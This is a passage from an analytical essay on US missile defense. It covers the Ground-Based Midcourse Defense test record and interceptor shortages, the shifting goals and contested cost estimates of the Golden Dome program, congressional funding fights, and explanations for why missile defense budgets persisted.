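The most recent of these assessments is the American Physical Society's study, published in 2022 and revised in 2025. The study group asked what it would take to stop either one North Korean ICBM or ten fired in quick succession, accompanied by countermeasures that North Korea might have within 15 years. The group left out multiple and maneuvering warheads, which would make the problem harder. It concluded that the system's capabilities are low and will probably stay low for those 15 years. The study supports the earlier criticism but is not completely independent of it, because Coyle was a member of the group and Laura Grego, one of its two co-chairs, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

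The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version. In Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022), agency spokesman Robert Carver pointed out that GMD had hit both of its ICBM targets since 2017, in tests that included countermeasures. Agency officials have long argued that outside scientists use old and inaccurate data because the accurate figures are secret. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, replied that the group had all the information it needed to draw general conclusions.

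Secrecy explains only part of this disagreement. Both sides agree that a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space, but they differ on how good North Korea's decoys are, and neither has shown publicly that it knows. The 2002 exemptions make the question harder to settle, because the agency does not have to consult defense intelligence analysts about the threats it designs against. Its simulations use its own models of enemy missiles, which the Defense Intelligence Agency has not validated.

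### How many interceptors an attack would use up

The American Physical Society says that the defense would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. The United States has 44. The table shows how many interceptors the defense would need for several attacks if sensors could not tell the decoys from the warheads.

| Attack | Possible warheads | Interceptors needed at four each | Interceptors needed at five each |
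|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missile, no decoys | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 missile with 10 decoys | 11 | 44 | 55 |
| 10 missiles, no decoys | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 missiles with 1 decoy each | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 missiles, no decoys | 50 | 200 | 250 |

A single missile with ten convincing decoys could use up the whole stock of interceptors, and so could ten missiles without decoys if commanders fired five interceptors at each.

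Firing several interceptors at a warhead helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting, the rate in tests, four of them stop a lone warhead about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.959). Against ten warheads, with four interceptors fired at each, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66 percent, which leaves roughly a one in three chance of losing at least one city. As with layers of defense, the extra shots add nothing if all four interceptors share a design flaw or home in on the same decoy.

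### What the interceptors have hit

The 55 percent comes from the American Physical Society's count of 11 successes in 20 intercept tests since 1999. The Pentagon counts 12 because it includes a September 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* quotes Michael Gilmore, a later director of operational testing, who called it "a hit, but not a kill". The Missile Defense Agency once claimed 12 out of 19, but it had counted one success twice and corrected the figure, according to Trimble's *MDA Acknowledges Double-Counting On Intercept Test Fact Sheet*.

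The Missile Defense Agency has also published a much better figure, 92 successes in 112 attempts, in a fact sheet that expressed confidence in its defenses against short-, medium- and long-range missiles. This total combines GMD with three other weapons that were originally designed to stop shorter-range missiles. GMD accounted for fewer than one in five of the attempts, so the 82 percent success rate is weak evidence of how well the defenses would work against ICBMs.

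The Union of Concerned Scientists counted eight successes in the system's first 17 intercept attempts, and the next three all succeeded. In 2017 an interceptor hit an ICBM-range target. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at another such target, in what Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* identifies as the first salvo test. In December 2023 an upgraded interceptor, which can engage sooner, hit an intermediate-range missile carrying countermeasures, according to The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*. Three hits in a row suggest that the repairs helped but don't prove it, because a run of three would happen by luck about one time in ten if the success rate were still eight in 17.

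None of the tests has closely resembled a real attack. The American Physical Society reports that the defenders knew when the target would launch, and that in every successful test the agency timed the collision so that sunlight lit up the target against a dark background. When the target carried decoys, engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance with how the decoys would differ in brightness from the warhead. As of 2021, no test had included what the agency and the Pentagon's testers call complex countermeasures, and the system has never faced more than one attacking missile at a time.

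The agency has practical reasons for testing so little. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, the agency has few spare interceptors, and safety rules prevent it from flying targets along the paths that North Korean missiles would take. It also regards tests as a way to show adversaries that their missiles are not worth building, which makes a public failure more damaging and a difficult test less attractive. By comparison, the Navy tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still fires about five a year. Simulation could fill some of the gap, but in 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged the agency's simulations insufficient for measuring the system's effectiveness.

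### Replacing the kill vehicle

The agency has mostly responded to failures by repairing the interceptors it had already installed. In 2009 the Obama administration limited the number of interceptors to 30 and put more emphasis on realistic testing. After a failed intercept in 2010, the agency took until 2014 to show in successful flights that it had resolved the problem. The administration had already reversed its limit in March 2013, weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, when it decided to add 14 interceptors for a total of 44. The deployed interceptors now carry three versions of the kill vehicle, each with a different success rate in tests.

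The American Physical Society counts seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle. The last, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, was supposed to be more reliable. The Pentagon canceled it in August 2019 because it had serious technical problems and its cost had tripled.

Its successor, the Next Generation Interceptor (NGI), is an entirely new missile that will carry several kill vehicles, so that one interceptor could attack several objects. This would not help to pick out the warhead. The Pentagon has estimated a lifetime cost of $18 billion for 31 interceptors, 21 to deploy and 10 to test. That is about $580 million each, including development, compared with about $70 million for each current interceptor. The American Physical Society expects the whole ground-based system to cost around $90 billion with these additions.

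The schedule has slipped by more than the auditors feared. The agency awarded development contracts in 2021 and told Breaking Defense in 2022 that interceptors would be in place by late 2028. In June 2024 GAO called the schedule optimistic and warned that the agency planned to overlap design with production. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reports that the plan allowed about six years from contract to first flight, although a 2019 study had found that comparable projects took about seven.

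The latest plan would take eight years. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told senators in April 2026 that the agency had revised the schedule about 18 months earlier because of trouble with the solid rocket motor. He said the final design review is due at the end of 2026 and the first flight test in 2029 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). The first flight will therefore come after the interceptors were supposed to be in their silos. The agency seems to have learned something from 2004, since Defense News reports that production depends on three intercept tests.

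### A small attack from North Korea

Officials have usually been modest about what the present system is for. The Obama administration's 2010 review made defending the homeland "against the threat of limited ballistic missile attack" its first priority. Trachtenberg notes that the administration refused to develop defenses against Russian or Chinese missiles. The Pentagon's testing office has repeatedly said that GMD can stop a "small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures" if all its sensors are working. At the April 2026 hearing, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, said the system was "specifically designed against a small-scale rogue attack from North Korea".

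Berkowitz's description is more specific than the original plan. In his 2002 directive, Bush referred to "hostile states" in general, and Kadish had told Congress that the agency would not design against a single specified threat. Officials could describe the system as a defense against North Korea only later, when Iraq was no longer considered a threat and Iran had still not flown an ICBM. They still have not said publicly how many missiles count as small-scale.

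Whether the system has met this goal depends on how many missiles it must stop. It would probably work against one or two missiles with simple decoys if commanders fired several interceptors at each. The recent tests support this, and even the American Physical Society allows that the system may have some capability against the simplest threats. The system would probably fail against ten missiles, because it would run short of interceptors even if North Korea used no decoys.

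North Korea is moving from the first case toward the second. The Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns* reports that the country has fewer than ten operational ICBMs now and could have about 50 within a decade. Even with the 21 new interceptors, the United States would have only 65. If a written requirement called for stopping, say, ten missiles, the agency would have to report a shortfall. Without one, the testing office's finding about a "small number" can remain true even as North Korea's force grows beyond that number.

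Commanders have expressed more confidence than the tests support. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded the defense of North America, said in 2021 that his command was ready at all hours for a North Korean launch and that he was confident in its capabilities. Commanders have reason to say this in public, since expressing doubt could encourage an attack. A defense that lets some missiles through may still have some value as a deterrent or in a crisis, but the American Physical Society's study did not address that question.

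The replacement's task has meanwhile grown. The Pentagon began the Next Generation Interceptor in response to North Korea's progress. At the April 2026 hearing, three years before the missile's first flight, Collins described it as a defense against "peer and rogue" ICBMs, which adds Russia and China to the threat.

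## Golden Dome: a wide goal in 2025 and a narrower one in 2026

On 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a "next-generation missile defense shield". His order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to defend citizens and critical infrastructure against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". Trump complained in it that American policy since 2002 had dealt only with rogue states and with accidental or unauthorized launches. President George H. W. Bush had proposed GPALS in 1991 to counter almost exactly those dangers.

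Trump wanted protection from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which added Russia and China to North Korea and Iran. The defense had to stop ballistic missiles, advanced cruise missiles, and hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. He asked for interceptors in orbit, and for shorter-range weapons that could defeat an attack on cities, known as a *countervalue* attack. Reagan had spoken only of strategic nuclear missiles, so Trump's stated goal was wider.

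Like Reagan, Trump gave no interception rate. The secretary of defense had 60 days to submit a design and "capabilities-based requirements". The Missile Defense Agency had used nearly the same term since its founding to describe building a defense without one specified threat.

### From any attack to five kinds of attack

General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force took charge of the program, by then called Golden Dome. According to *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (Liang, 2025), he had until late September 2025 to work out an "objective architecture", the full set of sensors and weapons that the Pentagon plans to build. The Pentagon has kept it secret. In December he still described the aim broadly, promising a layered defense against "an attack against the homeland" without limiting the attack's size or source (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, *Defending the Homeland RNDF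 2025 Transcript*, 2025).

Marc Berkowitz of the Pentagon gave a more specific list on 27 April 2026, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said Golden Dome would defend against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks". Trump had considered defending against the first three too modest a goal. A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. A coercive attack is a limited one meant to force a concession. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, one speaker imagined China firing a single shot at the United States to test its resolve before invading Taiwan.

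On 17 September Guetlein told a conference in Ohio that the program was prioritizing defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the first public detail on how the Pentagon would realistically carry out Trump's order.

| Kind of attack | GPALS, 1991 | Trump's order, January 2025 | Berkowitz, April 2026 | Guetlein's priority, September 2026 |
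|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | Yes | Yes, as part of "any" attack | Yes | Not named |
| Unauthorized launch | Yes | Yes, as part of "any" attack | Yes | Not named |
| A few missiles from a rogue state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decapitation | Not named | Yes, as part of "any" attack | Yes | Yes |
| Limited coercive strike | Not named | Yes, as part of "any" attack | Yes | Yes, perhaps only as a form of decapitation |
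| Large attack by Russia or China | No | Yes, as part of "any" attack | Not named | Not named |

The 2026 lists go somewhat beyond GPALS. Decapitation and coercion bring in Russia and China, which have weapons that no rogue state can match. A few missiles fired at Washington from a submarine near the coast could be harder to stop than the same number from North Korea, because the defense would have less time. Still, GPALS would have covered some of these attacks too, since Bush had promised protection from limited strikes "whatever their source". Both 2026 lists omit the large deliberate attack, which was the hardest part of what Trump had added.

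Berkowitz's reasoning at the hearing called for a broader defense than his list described. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, asked why deterrence would not work against China as it had for decades against the Soviet Union. Berkowitz answered that stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation". That argument, which is close to Reagan's, supports a defense that can stop a massive attack. A defense that handled every item on Berkowitz's list would leave American cities about as vulnerable to the full Russian arsenal as they are now.

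### Is it only the first stage?

Supporters can answer that the goal is intact and that officials have only said what comes first. Guetlein described two stages in September. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons and sensors to deal with decapitation and rogue attacks. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology. He had not invented the stages to excuse a retreat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge* quotes him in December 2025 as saying that the 2028 version "will not be the final capability". He gave both dates a month later, according to the same magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Trump's order also allowed for gradual progress, since it called for a list of places to "progressively defend" against attacks on cities by nuclear powers.

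Guetlein also made broad promises at the April hearing. He told King that Golden Dome "is designed to protect the entire homeland", including Alaska and Hawaii and eventually Guam, from drones, cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles. In his written testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026), he named China and Russia as the reason for replacing a system designed for rogue states.

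But a defense can cover a wide area and still stop only a small attack. The present ground-based system is already meant to protect all 50 states, yet ten missiles could exhaust its interceptors. Guetlein could therefore protect the entire homeland from a small attack without meeting the order's goal. Not every supporter of the program has accepted even his promise about area. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon policy official, told King at a second hearing on 29 September that he was not saying every citizen could be protected, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Trachtenberg, too, expected deployment in phases.

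The argument from stages explains Guetlein's September speech better than Berkowitz's April list. Guetlein was talking about priorities, but Berkowitz was describing Golden Dome as a whole and mentioned no later stage that would add defense against a large attack. He may not have meant the list to be complete. Guetlein described the second stage by its technologies, including directed energy and "quantum", and did not say what size of attack it should defeat, so his description doesn't settle whether defense against a large attack would come later. SDI had the same gap in 1987, when officials called Phase I a first step but had not defined the next one.

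Officials have also returned to the 1987 language about effectiveness. Berkowitz said that several layers would "complicate adversary attack planning", and Guetlein wrote that each new capability "increases doubt in the minds" of possible attackers. Admiral Crowe had required Phase I to create uncertainty for Soviet planners, but his requirement also included percentages, though they were secret. Any working interceptor adds some doubt, so a program judged only by whether it adds doubt cannot fail.

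On the public evidence, officials have narrowed the goal for 2028 and left the goal for 2035 undefined. A declining threat does not explain the change, as it could in 1991, when the Soviet Union was weakening. Guetlein told senators in April that China was on track to double its missile systems and was building hundreds of solid-fueled ICBMs. He gives speed as the reason for starting with existing weapons. That is a sensible reason to do that work first, but it would not be a sufficient reason to drop defense against a large attack permanently.

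### The price of what Trump ordered

When Trump presented Golden Dome at the White House in May 2025, he put the cost at $175 billion. By the spring of 2026 Guetlein's figure was about $185 billion through 2035. The extra $10 billion was for speeding up work on space systems that the original design had not included. (The transcript of the April hearing has $183 billion, but the sum Guetlein described there and his written testimony both give $185 billion.)

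On 12 May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published an estimate more than six times as high. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a defense broadly like the one in Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, had requested the estimate in June 2025. CBO could not price the actual program because the Pentagon had not disclosed what it would deploy or in what quantities. CBO therefore worked from the order and assumed one layer of interceptors in orbit, two surface layers that each cover a wide area, and a fourth layer of regional defenses.

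The orbiting layer accounts for $743 billion of the total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's reasoning. CBO assumed that a regional power such as North Korea launches ten ICBMs at nearly the same time and that the defense fires twice at each, so 20 interceptors must be within reach during the boost phase. Because satellites keep moving, that takes about 7,800 interceptors in orbit, or 390 for each one within reach. This falls between the results of the simple orbital calculation for three-minute and four-minute burns, so CBO's number does not look inflated.

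Drag from the thin upper atmosphere would also bring each satellite down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. Over 20 years it would need about 30,000 satellites, which would cost $660 billion at CBO's average price of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would not help much. The analysts had already assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, below what companies typically charge today, and at that price launches made up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

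Even this system would fall short of the order. CBO warned that it would not "be able to fully counter a large attack" that Russia or China might launch, and that either country could overwhelm it with its current forces. The $1.2 trillion would therefore buy a limited defense with very wide coverage. No official estimate exists for a system that could stop "any foreign aerial attack", if one is possible at all. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, has tried to estimate costs for different goals, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* gives his range as $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. The orbiting interceptors account for most of the spread.

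### Guetlein's objection

"They're not estimating what we're building," Guetlein told a conference soon after CBO's estimate appeared (Breaking Defense, 2026). In his view, CBO had taken old weapons at old prices and multiplied them by the size of the country. At a hearing in April, King had asked about the planned defense of Guam, which an Army general put at about $3.5 billion, and later calculated that $175 billion would protect only 50 places at that price. Guetlein explained his alternative to King at the same hearing by comparing the country to a museum, where guarding a single jewel takes a lot of equipment but guards around the building protect everything inside.

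Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, also pointed to the number of assumptions CBO had made. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the analysts did not know what Golden Dome would cost, and gave them credit for admitting it. This is fair, and the analysts themselves called their design "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

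Guetlein's museum argument is reasonable for the surface layers, where a shared network of radars could replace many separate ones. It does not apply in orbit, because the number of satellites needed depends mainly on how they move and how fast the interceptors fly. New technology could still make each satellite cheaper. Nobody has shown that contractors can cut the price from $22 million to $2.2 million, but if they did, 30,000 satellites would cost $66 billion, which might fit within Guetlein's budget.

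Leaving out the orbiting layer would not close the gap either, because the rest of CBO's system costs $448 billion. Around $300 billion of that is for acquisition, the part most comparable to Guetlein's figure, though some of it would be spent after 2035. CBO suggested that the Pentagon was planning something more limited than the order describes, expected other budgets to pay for part of it, or both. Guetlein's insistence that the program is affordable because it differs from CBO's version makes it more likely that the order's goal has shrunk, unless the cost of the weapons falls sharply.

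CBO could have checked this with information from the program. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reported that in May Guetlein suggested the analysts had not come to his office. But David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security work, said at the Brookings Institution on 19 August that Guetlein's office had repeatedly refused requests for a briefing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). Bureaucracy Times, a small blog that follows federal agencies, reports that the first briefing took place on 25 September, four months after the estimate and four days before Mosher testified to the Senate.

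In a Washington Post article published a day before that briefing, Guetlein called the estimates near $1.2 trillion sensational and said his office had briefed congressional committees dozens of times, so members of those committees may know much more than the public. There are good reasons to hide where interceptors are and how they work, but it is harder to see why the size of the attack the system is designed to stop must be secret, since officials published that figure for GPALS. Rep. Beyer's office released a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that said there was "no reasonable justification" for withholding the mission and the number of interceptors.

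### The interceptor contest

The Space Force is trying to bring down the price of orbiting interceptors through a contest among 12 companies. It pays prizes to those that pass each of four tests, or gates, instead of paying one contractor to develop a design. Guetlein announced on 11 August that all 12 appear to have passed the first gate. That gate covered designs and components. The Arms Control Association, citing Bloomberg, says that companies had to move data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrate propulsion, and that not all had to show the same things.

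The second gate requires a prototype that can fly to a chosen point in space, with flights starting in 2027. Each company that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. If all 12 pass, the Space Force will pay about $1.55 billion, nearly half of the $3.2 billion it expects to spend on prizes. A company does not have to prove that its weapon works in space until the third gate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

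The method has some advantages over the way the Pentagon bought ground-based interceptors after 2002. Companies must show results before they receive the larger payments, and the Space Force can stop before it orders a constellation. But a successful interceptor would not show that a constellation could stop an attack, because that depends on how many missiles it would face, and the Pentagon has not made that number public. Guetlein's own office would also judge whether a full constellation is feasible.

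Guetlein has left open the possibility of dropping the interceptors. At the April hearing he said the program had "pathways to pivot away" from any part that could not be delivered on time, and Defense One reported in May that he had conceded the interceptors might cost too much to build. Trump specifically requested them in his order, so dropping them would be a further change to the plan, although it might be a wise one. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who both helped lead the American Physical Society's study, gave their verdict on the whole program in the title of an October article, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026).

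### King's objection and the appropriators' cut

Congress gave Golden Dome its first large sum, nearly $25 billion, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, before CBO or anyone else had published a full estimate. About $5.6 billion of it was for orbiting interceptors. Republicans passed the act through *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for Golden Dome, again through reconciliation, and only $398 million through the regular budget, so about 98 percent of the money depended on a bill that Congress might never pass.

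King attacked this arrangement in April. He called the money a "reconciliation slush fund" and said it let almost a quarter of the defense budget bypass the committees that normally examine it. Berkowitz replied that it was a one-time request, meant to speed up the president's initiative and allow for fast-changing technology. King pointed out that the arrangement was already in its second year and that the same reasons would apply to any major weapon.

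Republicans also had doubts about relying on reconciliation. Deb Fischer, who chairs the subcommittee, warned against counting on it and asked for more information, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. On 11 August, Guetlein said that if lawmakers did not find the money, "there's no Golden Dome because there is no funding" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated that a second reconciliation package was unlikely.

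Golden Dome continued in October using the 2025 money, while Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps regular spending near the previous year's level. The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in mid-November that all of its funds were under contract and that the stopgap was no concern, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

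That week the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its own plan, which would give Golden Dome $9.4 billion in regular funds on top of the $398 million, or about 56 percent of the total request. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) describes this as a deep cut, and in dollars it was. The plan would also make the program's funding more secure, because lawmakers renew regular funds every year and a continuing resolution can extend them. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money after almost a year. That figure covers the whole department, so it does not contradict Holmes.

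The appropriators said they supported Golden Dome but attached conditions. They would abolish its separate fund and move the money into two existing budget lines, which would restore the usual controls but could make the program's total cost harder to add up. They noted that CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate was far from the numbers the program had given them. Their bill would require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of becoming law and an updated estimate from Guetlein with the 2028 budget.

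In early December 2026, the spending bill had not passed, and Congress was still working on the annual defense authorization bill (S. 4784 in the Senate), which sets policy but does not provide money. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought a smaller bill to cover the costs of military operations in Venezuela and Iran might still be possible.

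Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then be unable to pass a reconciliation bill alone, so Golden Dome will need votes from Democrats, who have been asking what it is for. Cancellation seems unlikely while Trump can veto a spending bill and Republicans such as the Senate's appropriators support the program, but cuts to its budget seem more likely. If the demand for an independent estimate survives, the estimators will need to know how many missiles the system must stop, though their estimate may well be classified.

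## Why the programs kept their funding

Congress has funded missile defense every year since SDI's first budget, through each change of goal. Politicians and scholars have offered several explanations, including a growing missile threat and the interests of contractors. Some of these explanations can be checked against the budget record.

### Forty years of budgets

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists what each president requested and what Congress appropriated for the agency and its two predecessors. Dividing each appropriation by the economy-wide price index in the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024) adjusts it for inflation. The 1993 appropriation of $3.8 billion, for example, equals about $7.6 billion in 2025 dollars (3.8 / 0.5007).

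The figures after 2016 are less uniform because some are requests and others are authorizations, the ceilings Congress sets in its defense policy bills. The 2017 request comes from CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money*, and the 2018 and 2019 authorizations come from its *Dissecting the Big Missile Defense Plus-up* and *FY 2021 Missile Defense and Defeat Budget Tracker*. CSIS's *Inflection Point* covers 2020 and 2021, Shephard Media's *US Missile Defense Agency's budget could be cut by $2.6 billion* covers 2024, and Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency's FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025) covers 2025 and 2026. Each row begins with the first budget after a change of goal.

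| Fiscal years | Change of goal | Billions of 2025 dollars, year by year | First year against the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | SDI begins | 3.5, 6.9, 7.7 | – |
| 1988–1991 | Phase I | 8.4, 8.3, 8.7, 6.1 | +9% |
| 1992–1993 | GPALS | 8.4, 7.6 | +38% |
| 1994–1999 | Theater defense comes first | 5.5, 5.4, 6.4, 6.8, 6.9, 6.3 | −28% |
| 2000–2002 | National Missile Defense Act | 6.4, 8.3, 13.2 | +1% |
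| 2003–2017 | Fixed requirement dropped | 12.3, 12.5, 14.2, 11.9, 14.0, 12.7, 13.0, 11.3, 11.9, 11.6, 10.3, 10.1, 10.2, 10.8, 9.6 (requested) | −7% |
| 2018–2025 | Congress removes the word "limited" | 2018: 13.4 (authorized); 2019: 12.3 (authorized); 2020: 13.0; 2021: 10.8 (requested); 2024: 11.0; 2025: 10.4 | – |
| 2026 | Golden Dome | 12.9 (requested) | +24% |

Changing the goal had no consistent effect on the next budget. The 38 percent rise after GPALS mostly reversed a 30 percent cut the year before. The second-steepest fall in the table followed Les Aspin's decision to put theater defense first. The largest rise after SDI's first years was 60 percent in fiscal year 2002, but George W. Bush's administration proposed that budget before Donald Rumsfeld dropped the fixed requirement.

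SDI is the most famous of these programs but not the most expensive. Appropriations averaged $7.3 billion a year from 1985 to 1993 and $12.0 billion from 2002 to 2016, in 2025 dollars. They were higher in the later period partly because the agency had begun to buy and operate weapons, many of them to defend troops and allies. The 2026 figure understates the cost of Golden Dome because much of its money goes to other parts of the Pentagon.

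### How Congress cut SDI without ending it

GAO put total spending on SDI through fiscal year 1993 at $30.4 billion, including $1.7 billion for the Department of Energy. By GAO's count, Congress appropriated an average of 29 percent less than requested, with yearly gaps of 20 to 36 percent. The Missile Defense Agency's rounded figures give an average gap of about 25 percent. They imply cuts of 18 percent in 1989 and 13 percent in 1990, both below GAO's range, so the two sources disagree about at least those years.

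The agency's figures also suggest that Congress often set these amounts by compromising between the House and Senate bills. In five of the nine years, the final appropriation was within $100 million of the midpoint between the two. For 1991, the House proposed $2.3 billion, the Senate $3.6 billion, and Congress appropriated $2.9 billion. Relative to the president's request, that House bill made the deepest cut of the period, but it would still have provided about half of what he wanted. Neither chamber's appropriations bill ever proposed ending the program, so a compromise between them could reduce its funding but not eliminate it.

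These cuts probably helped narrow the goal. GAO found that they fell disproportionately on advanced technologies, with directed-energy weapons accounting for nearly half the shortfall in 1987. Reagan's original goal depended on those weapons. In 1991 managers canceled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and aiming beams, after spending $600 million on it. They also reduced a large laser project to basic technology work after building a $72.4 million facility for it. GAO says managers cut this research to keep other systems on schedule for a deployment decision in the early 1990s.

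In July 1990 two Democratic senators, Jeff Bingaman and Richard Shelby, proposed cutting space-based interceptors and protecting long-term work on lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal* objected that this would turn SDI into a "pointless research program" that could not keep the support of Congress or the public. At least some of SDI's supporters therefore thought the program would survive only if it had a goal it could reach soon.

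### Threat

Presidents have usually said that funding depended on the missile threat. Spring made this case for GPALS in 1991, arguing that the attacks now feared would be smaller than a Soviet one but more likely. If this explanation is right, funding should rise when enemies gain missiles and fall when they lose them.

Changes in the foreign threat explain funding well in two episodes. Funding fell by 28 percent in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, and that November the administration asked for another $4.7 billion for missile defense and for ways of destroying missiles before launch. CSIS expected the resulting appropriations to be the highest in a decade.

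Missile defense funding often changed without a matching change in the threat. From 1996 to 1998, Congress gave the program more than President Clinton requested, although the latest intelligence estimate forecast that no new missile would be able to reach the 48 contiguous states for 15 years. From 2007 to 2016, the Missile Defense Agency's budget fell by 23 percent after inflation, according to CSIS, while North Korea kept testing long-range rockets. *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021* (von Hippel, 2021) attributes the three main rises since 1980 to Reagan's initiative, Bush's deployment order, and the enthusiasm of Congress and the Trump administration after 2016. The last rise may have been partly a response to North Korea.

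### Bargaining

During the 1980s the White House also defended SDI as a way to get arms reductions. GAO, citing Caspar Weinberger's memoirs, reports that the White House called the program "a main inducement for the Soviets to negotiate for deep cuts". If the Soviets feared SDI, they might give up missiles in exchange for limits on it. The program would then be worth funding even if it never worked, but only until the United States made the trade or had nobody left to bargain with.

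The bargaining argument fits Safeguard best. The Nixon administration accepted strict limits on missile defense in the 1972 treaty, and Congress closed the only site a few years later. Reagan had a similar opportunity to trade away SDI in October 1986, when Soviet negotiators demanded that the United States confine the program to laboratory research, but he refused. SDI may still have influenced Moscow, since a government may get concessions by refusing to trade. But the bargaining argument cannot explain why funding continued after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. By then, Bush had already given supporters another reason to fund missile defense with GPALS.

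### Insurance

A government might also pay for missile defense as insurance against an uncertain danger, and it could reasonably keep paying even when the danger looks small. According to GAO, one of SDI's purposes was to keep open the option of deploying quickly if the Soviets broke the ABM Treaty. The Rumsfeld Commission's argument that a missile could appear with little warning also supports paying for such insurance.

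How much a missile defense is worth depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $12 billion a year and that losing one city would cost $2 trillion. If the defense would stop an attack half the time, it is worth its price when the chance of an attack exceeds 1.2 percent a year, because 12 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 0.012. If it would work only one time in ten, the chance would have to exceed 6 percent. A buyer who reasoned this way would want realistic tests before paying for more interceptors.

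The modest research budgets of the late 1990s fit this explanation, but the years after 2002 do not fit as well, because the agency installed most of its interceptors before their design had hit a target. Officials could answer that some protection was better than none while North Korea was working on a missile. Nobody can tell from a year without an attack whether the insurance was wise, worthless or unnecessary, so experience alone will rarely persuade anyone to cancel it.

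### Sills: a new goal for an old organization

In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied how an organization can outlive its purpose. His case was the American foundation that raised money to fight polio through the March of Dimes. Jonas Salk's vaccine, licensed in 1955, was about to remove the foundation's main reason to exist. Sills argued that members valued the organization itself, with its national network of volunteers, and would find it another goal, a process he called the *succession of goals*. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects.

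SDI seems to have been in a similar position in 1990. The Soviet threat was shrinking, the program had staff and half-developed weapons, and Henry Cooper's review proposed a mission that could use both the staff and the weapons. Aspin later renamed the organization and changed its top priority.

But the polio foundation had largely achieved its goal, while SDI had not. Phase I is an even poorer fit, because the Soviet missiles that SDI was supposed to stop were still there in 1987. Many of the new goals also came from outside the organization. GAO notes that Congress began the emphasis on theater defense in 1990, before Bush announced GPALS. In 1995 Congress pushed for national missile defense, which the administration had made a second priority. Sills's theory explains well why an organization accepts a new goal, but not why Congress pays for it. In 1994, for example, the organization survived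 with its new priorities but lost more than a quarter of its money.

### Staw: throwing good money after bad

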